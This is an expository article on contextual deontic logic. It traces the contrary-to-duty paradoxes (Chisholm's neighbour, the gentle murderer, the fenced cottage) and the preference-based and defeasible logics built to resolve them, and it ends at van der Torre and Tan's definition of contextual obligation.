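# Contextual deontic logic: representing violated and context-dependent obligations for artificial agents

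## Obligations that apply after a violation: the problem from 1963 to the 1980s

Contextual deontic logic is a family of formal systems for reasoning about what someone ought to do after breaking a norm. It belongs to deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. The computer scientist Leendert van der Torre developed these systems between 1997 and 2003, at first with his Rotterdam colleague Yao-Hua Tan. The first of the two versions, from 1997, attaches an "unless" clause to every obligation. The second, from 2003, relies on assumptions about which matters have no bearing on each other.

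Borrowers ought to return library books by the due date, and a borrower who fails to do so ought to pay a fine. People should not trade drugs, but a dealer who does should pay tax on the income. The duties to pay the fine and the tax are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when someone has violated another obligation, called the primary obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* connects them with apology, compensation, punishment and damage control. Most people neglect a duty now and then, and it still matters what they do next. Lawyers and parents handle such rules without trouble, but logicians found them surprisingly hard to express in formal logic. The problem was more than thirty years old by the time researchers wanted to use deontic logic in legal knowledge-based systems. Van der Torre and Tan's *Contextual Deontic Logic* treats the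 resulting puzzles as the classic benchmarks of the field.

### Ideal worlds and the actual one

Modern deontic logic goes back to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Standard deontic logic, which became the reference system, defines "obligatory" using possible worlds, much as the logic of necessity defines "necessary". A possible world is a complete way things might be, so every sentence is either true or false in it. Some worlds are ideal, meaning that everyone in them does everything they ought to do. "A is obligatory", written OA, means that A holds in all the ideal worlds. A is permitted if it holds in at least one ideal world and forbidden if it holds in none.

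The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists three specifically deontic principles for the system:

- If A → B is obligatory and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory.
- If A is obligatory, then not-A is not obligatory. (This "no conflicts" principle holds because the semantics requires at least one ideal world, and no world contains both A and not-A.)
- Anything provable by logic alone is obligatory. Few people defend this as a claim about duty; it keeps the mathematics tidy.

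Together they yield a rule that causes many of the problems discussed below. If A logically implies B, then OA implies OB, because B is true in every ideal world where A is true. In particular, an obligation to do a and b implies an obligation to do a, an inference called weakening of the consequent.

The actual world need not be ideal. Suppose Smith kills Jones. He doesn't do so in any ideal world, so "Smith ought not to kill Jones" is still true. Obligation differs from necessity in this respect, because whatever is necessary is the case, while people sometimes leave their obligations unfulfilled. Standard deontic logic can therefore record a violation as the formula O¬k ∧ k, where k stands for the killing and ¬ for "not". Problems arise when one tries to add what Smith should do given that he kills Jones.

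### Chisholm's neighbour

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example with four sentences. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem to describe an ordinary situation. They are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. If h stands for "he goes to help" and t for "he tells them", the sentences about helping and staying home are plainly Oh and ¬h. The other two are conditionals, and in each the O can stand in front of the whole conditional or inside it, which gives four combinations.

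| If he goes, he should tell | If he doesn't go, he shouldn't tell | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | Ot and O¬t both follow: contradiction |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | The rule about not telling already follows from Oh |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | The rule about telling already follows from ¬h |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | Both rules are redundant |

The contradiction in the top row comes from combining two ways of deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. Factual detachment requires the condition to be true: he isn't going, so he ought not to tell. Deontic detachment requires the condition to be obligatory: he ought to go, so he ought to tell. Each seems reasonable by itself, but a logic that allows both without restriction implies that the man ought to tell and ought not to tell.

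Writers disagreed about how serious the redundancy in the other rows is. In his doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Obligations*, van der Torre (1997) reports the philosopher James Tomberlin's complaint that the demand for independence begs the question, and adds that a stronger kind of "if" removes the redundancy anyway. The abstract of *On Chisholm's paradox* records a similar view, that standard deontic logic needs only a stronger conditional. But a stronger "if" in the third row achieves consistency only by giving up deontic detachment altogether, and people want that inference in most cases.

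Another solution appeals to time. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, retell the story with Arabella, who ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and ought to call ahead if she buys it. At first she has a duty to visit and to call. Once it is settled that she won't visit, she has a duty not to call. The two duties don't conflict because they hold at different times. That seems right for Arabella, but the next example was harder because no time passes between the violation and the duty that follows it.

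### The gentle murderer

James Forrester's paradox of 1984 needs only three sentences and a triviality. Smith ought not to kill Jones. If Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill him gently. Smith kills Jones. And, trivially, killing someone gently is killing him. Write g for "Smith kills Jones gently". Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, set out the derivation in standard deontic logic, which runs as follows:

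1. O¬k (premise: he ought not to kill)
2. k → Og (premise: if he kills, he ought to do it gently)
3. k (premise: he kills)
4. Og (factual detachment, from lines 2 and 3)
5. Ok (weakening, from line 4, because g logically implies k)
6. O¬k and Ok together break the "no conflicts" principle.

Line 4 means that a gentle killing occurs in every ideal world, and every gentle killing is a killing. Line 1 means that no killing occurs in any ideal world. Both can hold only if there are no ideal worlds, but the system requires at least one. The three sentences are therefore contradictory in this system, although a judge could reasonably assert them together.

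Distinguishing between the times of the duties doesn't solve the problem here, since Smith breaks the rule against killing and keeps or breaks the rule about gentleness in the same act. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, add that distinguishing states of affairs, which go in the condition, from acts, which go in the duty, doesn't solve it either, because killing and killing gently are both acts. They also give an example without acts, in which a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white.

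Dropping the "no conflicts" principle would allow Smith to have contradictory duties, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden in any system that otherwise resembles the standard one. Even without that consequence, the original sentences don't seem to describe a dilemma.

Dropping weakening is a more serious proposal, which Forrester himself suggested and Lou Goble later developed. Without weakening, line 5 no longer follows and the three sentences are consistent. Weakening also lets one infer "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" from "you ought to mail the letter", an oddity known as Ross's paradox, which is independent evidence against the rule. Prakken and Sergot object that someone told not to kill must be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling, and this inference is an instance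 of weakening. This is a good objection to giving up the rule entirely, but it leaves open whether some limited form would do. Van der Torre remarks that he found hardly any arguments for weakening in the literature.

The logician Bengt Hansson gave the diagnosis that most influenced later work, well before Forrester's example. Standard deontic logic classifies worlds only as ideal or not ideal, so it cannot distinguish a world with a gentle killing from one with a brutal killing. Yet "if you kill, kill gently" compares bad worlds with one another. Hansson wrote that after a forbidden act there should be an obligation "to make the best out of the sad circumstances", an obligation that can only be represented if the logic allows degrees of badness.

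### Obligations relative to a condition

Von Wright had already proposed a notation that can represent them. He treated conditional obligation as a single two-place expression, modelled on conditional probability, instead of combining O with an ordinary "if". The dyadic obligation O(a|b) means that a ought to be the case, given b. An unconditional obligation becomes O(a|⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is true no matter what. In this notation, Forrester's two norms are O(¬k|⊤) and O(g|k).

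The meaning of the notation depends on which inferences it supports, and researchers disagreed about one in particular, strengthening of the antecedent. This is the step from O(a|b) to O(a|b and c), by which a duty that holds under some condition still holds when further conditions are added. People rely on it constantly. A law against killing doesn't need to list times of day, because if Smith ought not to kill Jones, then he ought not to kill Jones in the morning.

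In 1974 Brian Chellas defined dyadic obligation so that strengthening the condition always works. O(a|b) says that in every possible situation where b holds, a is obligatory. If that is true of all b-situations, it is also true of those where c holds. Factual detachment follows from the definition, but so does the paradox. Strengthening O(¬k|⊤) gives O(¬k|k): given that Smith kills Jones, he ought not to kill him. Together with O(g|k), this means that, given the killing, Smith ought both not to kill and to kill gently. Under standard deontic logic, no possible situation can contain such a duty, so the two norms are consistent only if it is impossible for Smith to kill Jones.

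An obvious repair is to allow strengthening only where the duty could still be fulfilled, that is, where a, b and c are consistent together. This blocks O(¬k|k). It does not block a longer route, which matters for everything van der Torre did later:

1. O(¬k|⊤): he ought not to kill.
2. O(¬g|⊤): he ought not to kill gently (weakening, since not killing implies not killing gently).
3. O(¬g|k): given that he kills, he ought not to do it gently (restricted strengthening, which is allowed because a brutal killing is possible).
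4. O(g|k): given that he kills, he ought to do it gently (premise).

Lines 3 and 4 conflict, and the problem lies in line 3, a contrary-to-duty obligation derived from its own primary obligation. Van der Torre and Tan note that this is odd because one fulfils the duty in line 1 by not killing and the duty in line 3 by killing brutally. Nobody can fulfil both, although one is supposed to follow from the other. Chisholm's example fails in the same way once deontic detachment is allowed. Detachment combines the duty to help and the duty to tell if he helps into a duty to help and tell. Weakening reduces this to a duty to tell, and restricted strengthening then applies that duty to the situation where the man stays at home.

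### Ranking the bad worlds

Hansson, in 1969, and David Lewis, in 1974, instead gave up strengthening. Their logics start from a preference ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how good they are. O(a|b) is true when a holds in the best of the worlds where b holds. Lewis's official condition also allows for endless sequences of better and better worlds. In the version that Loewer and Belzer give, O(a|b) requires some world with both a and b that ranks above every world with b and without a. The two conditions are equivalent if every collection of worlds has a best member.

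A model with three worlds is enough for the gentle murderer. Rank 0 is best.

| World | Smith kills Jones (k) | Gently (g) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | no | no | 0 |
| Gentle killing | yes | yes | 1 |
| Brutal killing | yes | no | 2 |

O(¬k|⊤) is true because there is no killing in Peace, the best of all the worlds. To evaluate O(g|k), we consider only the worlds where k is true, which excludes Peace. The best remaining world is the one with the gentle killing, so this obligation is also true. Both norms hold in the same model, even if the brutal killing is what actually happens.

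The earlier derivations fail at the strengthening step, which goes from O(¬g|⊤) to O(¬g|k). O(¬g|⊤) is true, since there is no gentle killing in Peace, and weakening is still valid. But O(¬g|k) is false, because the best killing-world is a gentle one. O(¬k|k) is false for the same reason.

Ranking also works for Chisholm's sentences. If "helps and tells" has rank 0, "stays home and keeps quiet" has rank 1, and the two remaining combinations have rank 2, then all three of his norms are true, and the man can stay at home without causing a contradiction.

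In this model O(k|k) is true, which means that Smith ought to kill Jones, given that he kills him. This looks bad at first, but it follows because the best worlds in which Smith kills Jones are all worlds in which he kills Jones. Hansson interpreted the condition as describing circumstances that have come about, or unavoidably will, and that nobody can change afterwards. On this reading O(a|b) is advice to someone for whom b is already settled, and O(k|k) is empty because Smith no longer has a choice about whether to kill.

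On that reading, though, factual detachment fails. If Smith is killing Jones, then k and O(g|k) are both true, but O(g|⊤) is still false, because in the best world nobody is killed, even gently. Loewer and Belzer concluded that Lewis's logic cannot even express what Arabella or Smith *actually* ought to do. Its unconditional obligations describe a perfect world, and the actual world may be so far from perfect that the description gives no guidance. The same objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which questions what use these conditionals are if one can never detach the duty from its condition.

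The usual answer is to allow detachment once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still prevent it. This seems better than the unrestricted rule, under which the fact that Smith will kill Jones tomorrow could give Smith an unconditional duty to murder him gently, even though he could still avoid murdering anyone.

### The price

The Hansson-Lewis family handles the paradoxes correctly by removing strengthening of the antecedent, an inference that ordinary moral reasoning uses all the time. The philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda complained that this "looks like overkill". He argued that an added circumstance disturbs an obligation in only a few cases, yet the logic blocks the inference in every case. Loewer and Belzer list strengthening of the antecedent among the formulas that are not valid in Lewis's system. In that system, one can't derive from "Smith ought not to kill Jones"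 that Smith ought not to kill Jones in the morning.

Van der Torre's claim that these logics cannot have any restricted form of strengthening, because they have weakening, is true if consistency is the only restriction. But Lewis also assumed that the ranking is total, meaning that of any two worlds either one is better or they are equally good. On that assumption a more cautious form of strengthening is valid, in which a duty carries over to any added circumstance that is itself permitted. If it is permissible for it to be morning, then some of the best worlds are morning-worlds, and nobody kills in any of them, so Smith's duty holds in the morning too. This requires the permission as an extra premise, and Prakken and Sergot think the assumption of a total ranking is far too strong. Still, for innocent circumstances the loss of strengthening is smaller than Castañeda suggests.

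The cautious form is useless for violations, because a violation is by definition a circumstance that is not permitted. Prakken and Sergot illustrate this with two unconditional norms, one against killing and one against offering people cigarettes. Does the norm about cigarettes still bind someone who kills? Here are two rankings of the four possible worlds.

| World | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
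| No killing, no cigarette | 0 | 0 |
| No killing, cigarette | 1 | 1 |
| Killing, no cigarette | 2 | 3 |
| Killing, cigarette | 3 | 2 |

Both rankings satisfy both norms, since the best world contains neither a killing nor a cigarette. Under ranking A, the best world with a killing has no cigarette, so a killer ought not to offer one. Under ranking B, the killer ought to offer his victim a cigarette first. The two rankings are equally acceptable under these norms, so neither conclusion follows.

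Ranking B is acceptable if the only question is which killing-worlds are best, but it looks wrong if bad worlds are expected to match the ideal as closely as the violation permits. A legislator making rules for killers can set aside the norm against killing, which killers have already broken. On Prakken and Sergot's view, the legislator must still respect the norm about cigarettes, which killers can follow as easily as anyone else. Prakken and Sergot call the Hansson-Lewis logic "too weak" because it allows almost any ranking of the bad worlds. This freedom keeps the duties before and after a violation from contradicting each other, but it also means that a person who has broken one rule cannot work out from the norms alone which other rules still apply.

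## Is a violation a kind of exception? The dispute of the 1990s

By the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence had a well-developed way of handling general rules with exceptions. Several of them thought it would also help deontic logic, which needed to carry duties over into new circumstances without running into the paradoxes. They proposed treating "if you kill, kill gently" as an exception to "don't kill", much as penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. Researchers then disputed what happens to an obligation when someone breaks it.

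### Birds, penguins and default rules

Birds normally fly. If all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird, we conclude that she flies. If we then learn that she is a penguin, we take the conclusion back. Classical logic can't represent this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A logic is non-monotonic if adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

One of the best-known examples is the default logic that Ray Reiter published in 1980. A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion, such as "bird", "not a penguin" and "flies". With this rule, anyone who believes that Tweety is a bird may conclude that she flies, provided that "Tweety is not a penguin" is consistent with everything else they believe. They don't have to know that she isn't a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes default rules as permitting certain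 conclusions so long as these are consistent with what one knows.

A competing rule, "penguins don't fly", can also defeat the rule about birds. Many systems resolve such conflicts by specificity, meaning the rule with the narrower condition takes precedence. All penguins are birds, so the penguin rule is more specific.

Obligations look very similar to statements about what is normally true. Prakken and Sergot credit the logician David Makinson with the observation that the Hansson-Lewis formula O(a|b) can just as well mean that a holds in the most normal b-worlds. The mathematics is the same whether the ranking measures goodness or normality. The philosopher Carlos Alchourrón called a conditional defeasible if it does not allow strengthening of the antecedent, and by that standard every Hansson-Lewis obligation is defeasible.

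McCarty (1994), in *Defeasible Deontic Reasoning*, combined a deontic logic with a system for default reasoning and applied it to Chisholm's paradox. He wrote the norms with explicit exceptions, and also asked how far the exceptions could be inferred without being stated. Ryu and Lee (1995), in *Defeasible Deontic Reasoning and Its Applications to Normative Systems*, used defeasible reasoning and logic programming to model regulations in commercial law.

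The gentle murderer paradox shows why this approach is attractive. The harmful step in the paradox goes from "he ought not to kill gently" to "given that he kills, he ought not to do it gently". The norm O(g|k), under which a killer ought to be gentle, blocks this step because it has a narrower condition and requires the opposite. Where no competing norm exists, strengthening still works, so Smith's duty not to kill Jones carries over to the morning without a further premise, which was not possible in the Hansson-Lewis logics.

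Van der Torre criticised the general method, which a 1993 survey by John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa described as deleting the least important norms until the rest are consistent. He compared it to treating the symptoms of a disease. Chisholm's and Forrester's sentences seem consistent, so a technique for restoring consistency doesn't explain why the logic derives a contradiction from them. It also can't remove a conclusion that is odd but consistent, such as a duty to keep a promise and apologise for breaking it.

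### The cottage by the sea

Prakken and Sergot had a more damaging objection. They added an exception to their rules for holiday cottages, which now read as follows:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The white-fence rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the seaside rule is an ordinary exception. Suppose that breaking the no-fence rule carries a fine.

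| Cottage | No-fence rule | White-fence rule | Fine for having a fence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | kept | doesn't come up | no |
| Inland, white fence | broken | kept | yes |
| Inland, green fence | broken | broken | yes, and the colour is a further breach |
| By the sea, white fence | doesn't apply | kept, if it applies at all | no |

An inland owner and a seaside owner may have identical white fences, but only the inland owner owes a fine. If the white-fence rule defeated the no-fence rule, as "penguins don't fly" defeats "birds fly", the no-fence rule would stop applying as soon as a fence went up. It would then apply only to cottages without fences, so nobody could break it or owe the fine. By the same reasoning, Smith would commit no offence if he killed Jones gently.

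This seems to me a decisive objection to any system that finds exceptions by specificity alone.

It has less force against norms with explicit exceptions, because whoever writes them can list the sea as an exception and leave the white fence off the list. Libal, Pascucci and colleagues (2020), in *A Bimodal Simulation of Defeasibility in the Normative Domain*, encode a similar example in the programming language Prolog, with a dog in place of the sea. Their no-fence rule applies unless the program can prove that there is a dog, and a separate rule requires any fence to be white. They remark that the difference between an exception and a violation is essential for norms, but that Prolog offers no straightforward way to characterise it. They credit Robert Kowalski and Ken Satoh with one workaround, writing the penalty into the rule so that if there is no dog, either there is no fence or a sanction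 follows.

### What the agent takes as settled

Prakken and Sergot explain the duty to kill gently as an obligation that belongs to a context. Following the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, they take a context to be the acts or situations an agent regards as settled when deciding what to do. Someone deciding how to kill takes it for granted that he will kill. Rule-makers can foresee such contexts and write rules for them.

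Hansson had interpreted the condition of an obligation as circumstances that nobody can change any more. For Prakken and Sergot, whether something is settled is subjective. Smith may be able to put the knife down but have made up his mind to kill. A lawmaker doesn't have to respect his decision, so the law can forbid something that Smith regards as settled. A moral code can therefore contain both a duty not to kill and a duty to kill gently if he kills. The second duty guides him only while he takes the killing for granted, and the first binds him throughout.

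They therefore refuse to infer from O(g|k) and the fact of the killing that Smith ought, without qualification, to kill gently. The duty remains conditional on the killing. In this respect contrary-to-duty obligations differ from what the philosopher David Ross called prima facie duties in 1930. Suppose I have promised to visit a friend for tea, but my mother falls ill and needs someone to do her shopping. I have a prima facie duty to each of them, and must weigh the two to decide what I ought to do, all things considered. Prakken and Sergot think non-monotonic logic suits this kind of reasoning well. But Smith has nothing to weigh, because both his duties apply and he can be punished for killing however gently he did it.

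We can still weigh reasons within a context. In another of their examples, a friend has a personal problem that I shouldn't mention in his presence. If I do mention it, there may be reasons both to apologise and to let the matter rest. Weighing them may show that I ought to apologise, but this duty applies only given that I have mentioned the problem.

### Cancelling and overshadowing

In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) took a position between the two camps, which van der Torre developed in a chapter of his thesis. Both camps were represented at his thesis defence, by his supervisor, Lee, and by Sergot, who sat on the committee.

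In the thesis, as in Prakken and Sergot's work, a violated obligation remains in force. An exception *cancels* an obligation, so that it no longer applies. A violation only *overshadows* it, so that it still applies but no longer guides action. Reasoning about birds involves only cancelling. If penguins can't fly, it makes no sense to insist that they normally can, but it does make sense to insist that Smith still ought not to have killed Jones.

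Van der Torre nevertheless counts violation as one of three types of defeasibility, because it also limits strengthening of the antecedent. A duty that guides people in general may not guide someone who has already broken it.

*Factual defeasibility* occurs when a fact that violates an obligation overshadows it. No other norm has to be involved.

*Strong overridden defeasibility* occurs when a more specific norm cancels a general one. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, you shouldn't eat with your fingers, but if your host serves asparagus, you should. A guest who eats asparagus by hand hasn't broken the general rule.

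*Weak overridden defeasibility* occurs when one prima facie duty outweighs another. For example, someone might break a promise in order to prevent a disaster. The duty to prevent the disaster cancels the actual duty to keep the promise, but only overshadows the prima facie duty to keep it.

| Type | What defeats the duty | Example | Overshadows | Cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | a violating fact | an inland cottage has a fence | yes | no |
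| Strong overridden | a more specific norm | asparagus | no | yes |
| Weak overridden | a weightier duty | a promise broken to prevent a disaster | yes | yes |

Strong and weak overriding also differ when the overriding rule fails. Suppose the rule is that penguins don't fly and live in the Southern Hemisphere, and we meet a penguin that lives in the north. Under strong overriding, the rule that birds fly stays defeated, since penguins are exceptional birds wherever they live. Under weak overriding, the penguin rule defeats it only while the penguin rule is applicable. This penguin is a counterexample, so the rule that birds fly applies again and we conclude that the penguin flies. That conclusion is absurd for a penguin, but the same pattern makes sense for promises. Once it is too late to prevent the disaster, preventing it is no longer a reason to break the promise.

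Van der Torre and Tan also use another classification in *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations*, where they distinguish overridden, conflict and factual defeasibility.

### Right conclusions for the wrong reasons

Chisholm's example is the thesis's main evidence that specificity can't account for violations. Its norms are O(h|⊤), O(t|h) and O(¬t|¬h), where h means "he goes to help" and t means "he tells them he is coming". The last step of the paradox derives O(t|¬h) from O(t|⊤), so that a man who stays at home ought to tell them he is coming.

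Specificity blocks this step. The norm O(¬t|¬h) overrides O(t|⊤) because it has a narrower condition and requires the opposite. This correctly implies that the man who stays at home ought to keep quiet.

Van der Torre then changes the story, first by leaving out the norm against telling. Nothing now blocks the step, and it follows that a man who stays at home ought to tell his neighbours that he is on his way. This is just as absurd as before, so the norm against telling can't have been the reason the step was wrong.

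He also considers a version in which the man ought to help only if his neighbours have personally invited him. If i stands for the invitation, the same steps lead to O(t|i) and then to O(t|i ∧ ¬h), which says that if they invited him and he stays at home, he ought to tell them he is coming. The norm against telling can't block this, because staying at home isn't a special case of having an invitation. That norm also applies to an invited man who stays at home, so he again has contradictory duties.

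The problem in each version is that the duty to tell depends on the assumption that he will go. Once he stays at home, the assumption is false and the duty has lost its basis, whatever the other norms require. Van der Torre compares this to a pair of defaults. Students are usually adults, and adults usually have jobs, so we may guess that a particular student has a job. A more specific rule, such as that students usually don't have jobs, could defeat the guess, but so could the fact that this student is a child. Specificity treats Chisholm's case as if a competing rule had defeated the duty, when the fact that the man stays at home is enough to defeat it.

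The comparison also favours default reasoning. A default logic can represent both kinds of defeat, so the mistake was to rely on competing norms. Reiter's justifications turned out to be a good model for the assumptions behind a derived duty.

### When violations and exceptions meet

A working logic needs to handle both at once. To study this, van der Torre reworks the cottage rules. He replaces the sea with a dog, because an owner can decide whether to keep a dog but not where the sea is, and he turns the permission into a duty. With f for a fence, w for "it is white" and d for a dog, the norms are O(¬f|⊤), O(w ∧ f|f) and O(w ∧ f|d). He uses O(¬f|f) to record a violation: there is a fence, and there shouldn't be. (In the Hansson-Lewis logics this formula is false whenever a fence is possible.)

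The logic should yield O(¬f|f), because an owner with a fence and no dog has broken the rule. It shouldn't yield O(¬f|f ∧ d), because a dog owner is exempt from the rule. Specificity blocks both formulas, since the two white-fence norms are more specific than the no-fence norm.

One repair is to let a norm override another only if the first norm's condition is compatible with obeying the second. The dog norm can then override the no-fence norm, because owners can have a dog and no fence, but the norm for existing fences can't, because having a fence already violates the no-fence norm. Van der Torre finds this ad hoc and prefers a separate rule of inference, under which a duty still holds when it is violated. One may infer O(a|b ∧ ¬a) from O(a|b), which gives O(¬f|f) directly.

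Both repairs leave a gap, at least with the simplified definition of specificity he uses. Specificity prevents us from adding the dog to O(¬f|⊤). But we can add the fence first, to get O(¬f|f), and then the dog, because having a dog isn't a special case of having a fence. This gives the unwanted O(¬f|f ∧ d). To close the gap, the logic would have to compare each new condition with the condition of the original norm.

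A harder problem is that O(¬f|f) and O(w ∧ f|f) now both hold, so an owner with a fence ought to have no fence and also ought to have a white one. The same kind of clash made Chellas's logic fail on the gentle murderer. It does no harm in the fence example, because van der Torre deliberately assumes very few rules of inference and none of them combines the two duties. A fuller logic would have to distinguish the duty the owner has broken from the one he should now follow.

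The Reykjavik scenario, which Marvin Belzer introduced in 1986, is more ambiguous. An agent must not tell a secret to Reagan or to Gorbachev, but if he tells one of them, he should also tell the other. Suppose he tells both. If the conditional norms are exceptions to the prohibitions, each disclosure excuses the other and he has done nothing wrong. Van der Torre rejects this reading. The two prohibitions imply that the agent ought to keep the secret from at least one of the men, and if duties survive their violation, he still has that duty after telling both. According to van der Torre, this was the example McCarty analysed, treating it as two interacting Chisholm paradoxes, and McCarty too favoured a reading on which violations remain possible. So McCarty's version of the proposal was subtler than the analogy with penguins.

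### A disagreement about detachment

The collection *Defeasible deontic logic* (1998) includes an article by van der Torre and Tan on the "many faces" of defeasibility and one by Ryu and Lee that presents deontic logic as defeasible reasoning. By then, Prakken, Sergot and van der Torre agreed about most of the cases. They held that the inland owner owes the fine and that a logic based only on specificity can't explain why.

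Part of the remaining disagreement was about definitions. Prakken and Sergot treat defeasibility as a property of arguments: an argument is defeasible if it is valid on certain premises but further premises might invalidate it. This does not depend on whether a conditional allows strengthening. Van der Torre follows Alchourrón, for whom a conditional that does not allow strengthening is defeasible by definition.

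The two sides also had a substantive disagreement about when one may drop the condition from an obligation. Van der Torre allows this when the condition is all that anyone knows. If we know nothing about Chisholm's man, we can conclude that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. If we then learn that he is staying at home, we conclude instead that he ought not to tell them. A new fact has removed a conclusion, so this argument is defeasible even by Prakken and Sergot's definition. They avoid this result by keeping the condition attached, so that "he ought to tell" and "given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell" both remain true whatever we learn.

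Prakken and Sergot's approach describes the norms more faithfully, because learning that someone has broken a rule doesn't change the rules. Van der Torre's is closer to what a person needs when deciding what to do, since they must act on one duty or the other. The solution Prakken and Sergot sketch for ranking bad worlds also has a non-monotonic consequence relation, but a contrary-to-duty obligation never defeats its primary obligation there.

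Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, later revived the word "exception" in a weaker sense. They combine a primary obligation and its contrary-to-duty obligation into a single norm with ordered options, such as no fence or, failing that, a white fence. From the owner's point of view, the white fence is an exceptional but acceptable way to comply. They agree that a violated norm stays in force, and nothing in their system cancels or overrides it. The order of the options shows that the white fence is only second best, information that the comparison with penguins left out.

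## Obligations with an "unless" clause: the logic of 1997

Chisholm's man has a duty to tell his neighbours he is coming only on the assumption that he will go. In 1997 van der Torre and Tan presented a logic in which obligations include such assumptions, and van der Torre's thesis contains a longer version. A contextual obligation, O(a|b\c), has three places instead of two and means that a should be the case if b is, unless c is. The exceptions need not all be specified in advance, because most arise during a derivation, where they block later steps that would otherwise lead to a paradox.

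### Apples and pears

The example behind the logic has two rules for a shopper. She ought to buy apples or pears, and she ought not to buy apples. Together the rules require her to buy pears. But what should she do if she buys apples anyway?

Suppose that we may strengthen conditions, weaken duties and combine two duties that have the same condition. Then we can argue as follows:

1. O(apples ∨ pears|⊤): she ought to buy apples or pears (premise).
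2. O(¬apples|⊤): she ought not to buy apples (premise).
3. O(¬apples ∧ pears|⊤): she ought to buy pears and no apples (combining lines 1 and 2).
4. O(¬apples ∧ pears|apples): given that she buys apples, she ought to buy pears and no apples (strengthening).
5. O(pears|apples): given that she buys apples, she ought to buy pears (weakening).

Restricted strengthening rules out line 4, because nobody can buy apples and buy no apples. But the restriction doesn't help if we weaken first. Line 3 then gives O(pears|⊤), which we can strengthen to O(pears|apples) because one can buy both.

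The conclusion is unwanted because buying pears would now achieve nothing. The shopper has already obeyed the first rule by buying apples, and buying pears as well wouldn't undo the violation of the second.

Van der Torre concedes that the conclusion has a possible reading. If the condition is an ordinary "if", O(pears|apples) means that the shopper had to buy pears all along, even if she happens to buy apples, as a critic judging her afterwards might say. The 1997 logic is meant for the other reading, where the condition is settled and she wants to know what to do next.

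The shopper example is in one respect a better test case than the gentle murderer, because both of its rules are unconditional and the contrary-to-duty obligation appears only in the derivation. Forrester's second premise already mentions a violation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had earlier discussed the same pattern, with someone who should obey his father or his mother but should not obey his mother, and Horty had a similar example about military service. They were interested in when two duties may be combined, and didn't ask what follows if someone breaks one.

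### Two earlier remedies

The harmful derivations weaken a duty and then strengthen its condition. Two-phase deontic logic, the subject of the thesis's second chapter, forbids this order. Premises are phase-1 obligations, which we may combine and whose conditions we may strengthen. We may turn a phase-1 obligation into a phase-2 obligation at any time and then weaken it, but we can't turn it back into a phase-1 obligation. The shopper's duty to buy pears and no apples becomes a phase-2 duty to buy pears, which we can't carry over to the case where she buys apples.

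In *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan compare the two phases to the steps of a moral agent, who first works out how the law ranks the possible situations and then tries to bring about the best of them. But they list the conceptual interpretation of the phases as an open problem.

There is also the practical drawback that we can't use a conclusion as a premise in the next argument, because the two are different kinds of formula. Suppose a further rule requires anyone who buys pears to bring a bag. After showing that the shopper ought to buy pears, we can't apply the bag rule to that result. We have to start again from the phase-1 duty to buy pears and no apples.

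Labelled deontic logic has only one kind of obligation, but it attaches a label, which is a set of formulas, to each obligation. A premise's label contains its own consequent, and a derived obligation's label combines the labels of all the premises used to derive it. We may strengthen an obligation's condition only if the new condition is consistent with everything in the label. The shopper's duty to buy pears has the label {apples ∨ pears, ¬apples}. We cannot add "she buys apples" to its condition, because that would contradict ¬apples.

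Van der Torre explains the labels by comparing obligations with knowledge. Someone who knows the laws of mathematics implicitly knows Fermat's last theorem, but may never have thought of it. Similarly, premises are explicit obligations and their consequences are implicit ones. The label records which explicit obligations an implicit one was derived from.

The labels also help to explain the two phases. Van der Torre and Tan report a theorem about a labelled logic in which one must always be able to fulfil a derived duty together with each duty it came from. They report that adding the ban on strengthening after weakening does not change what can be derived in this logic, so the ban is less arbitrary than it looks.

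But labelled logic has no semantics. We have rules for manipulating labelled obligations but no independent account of when such an obligation is true, so we can't check whether the rules are correct. Its language also has no way to state facts, so we can't use it to record that a violation has occurred.

### Comparing worlds

Contextual obligations need only one phase and get their meaning from a preference ordering. The underlying logic, CT4O, comes from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier's work on default reasoning. Ordinary modal logic has an operator for what holds in all worlds accessible from a given world. In *Inaccessible Worlds and Irrelevance*, Boutilier (1991) proposed a logic that can also express what holds in the inaccessible worlds.

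In CT4O, one world is accessible from another if it is at least as good, so the formula □a is true in a world w if a holds in every world at least as good as w. A second operator covers the remaining worlds. With both operators, we can state that something holds in every world. By the main axiom linking them, if there is a world from which a holds in all accessible worlds and b holds in all inaccessible ones, then "a or b" holds in every world.

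The ordering has to satisfy only two conditions. Every world is at least as good as itself, and if u is at least as good as v and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. Two worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Lewis's total ranking ruled out incomparable worlds, but the solution to the shopper's problem depends on them.

The definition is as follows:

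**O(a|b\c) is true when no world with b and ¬a is at least as good as any world with a, b and ¬c.**

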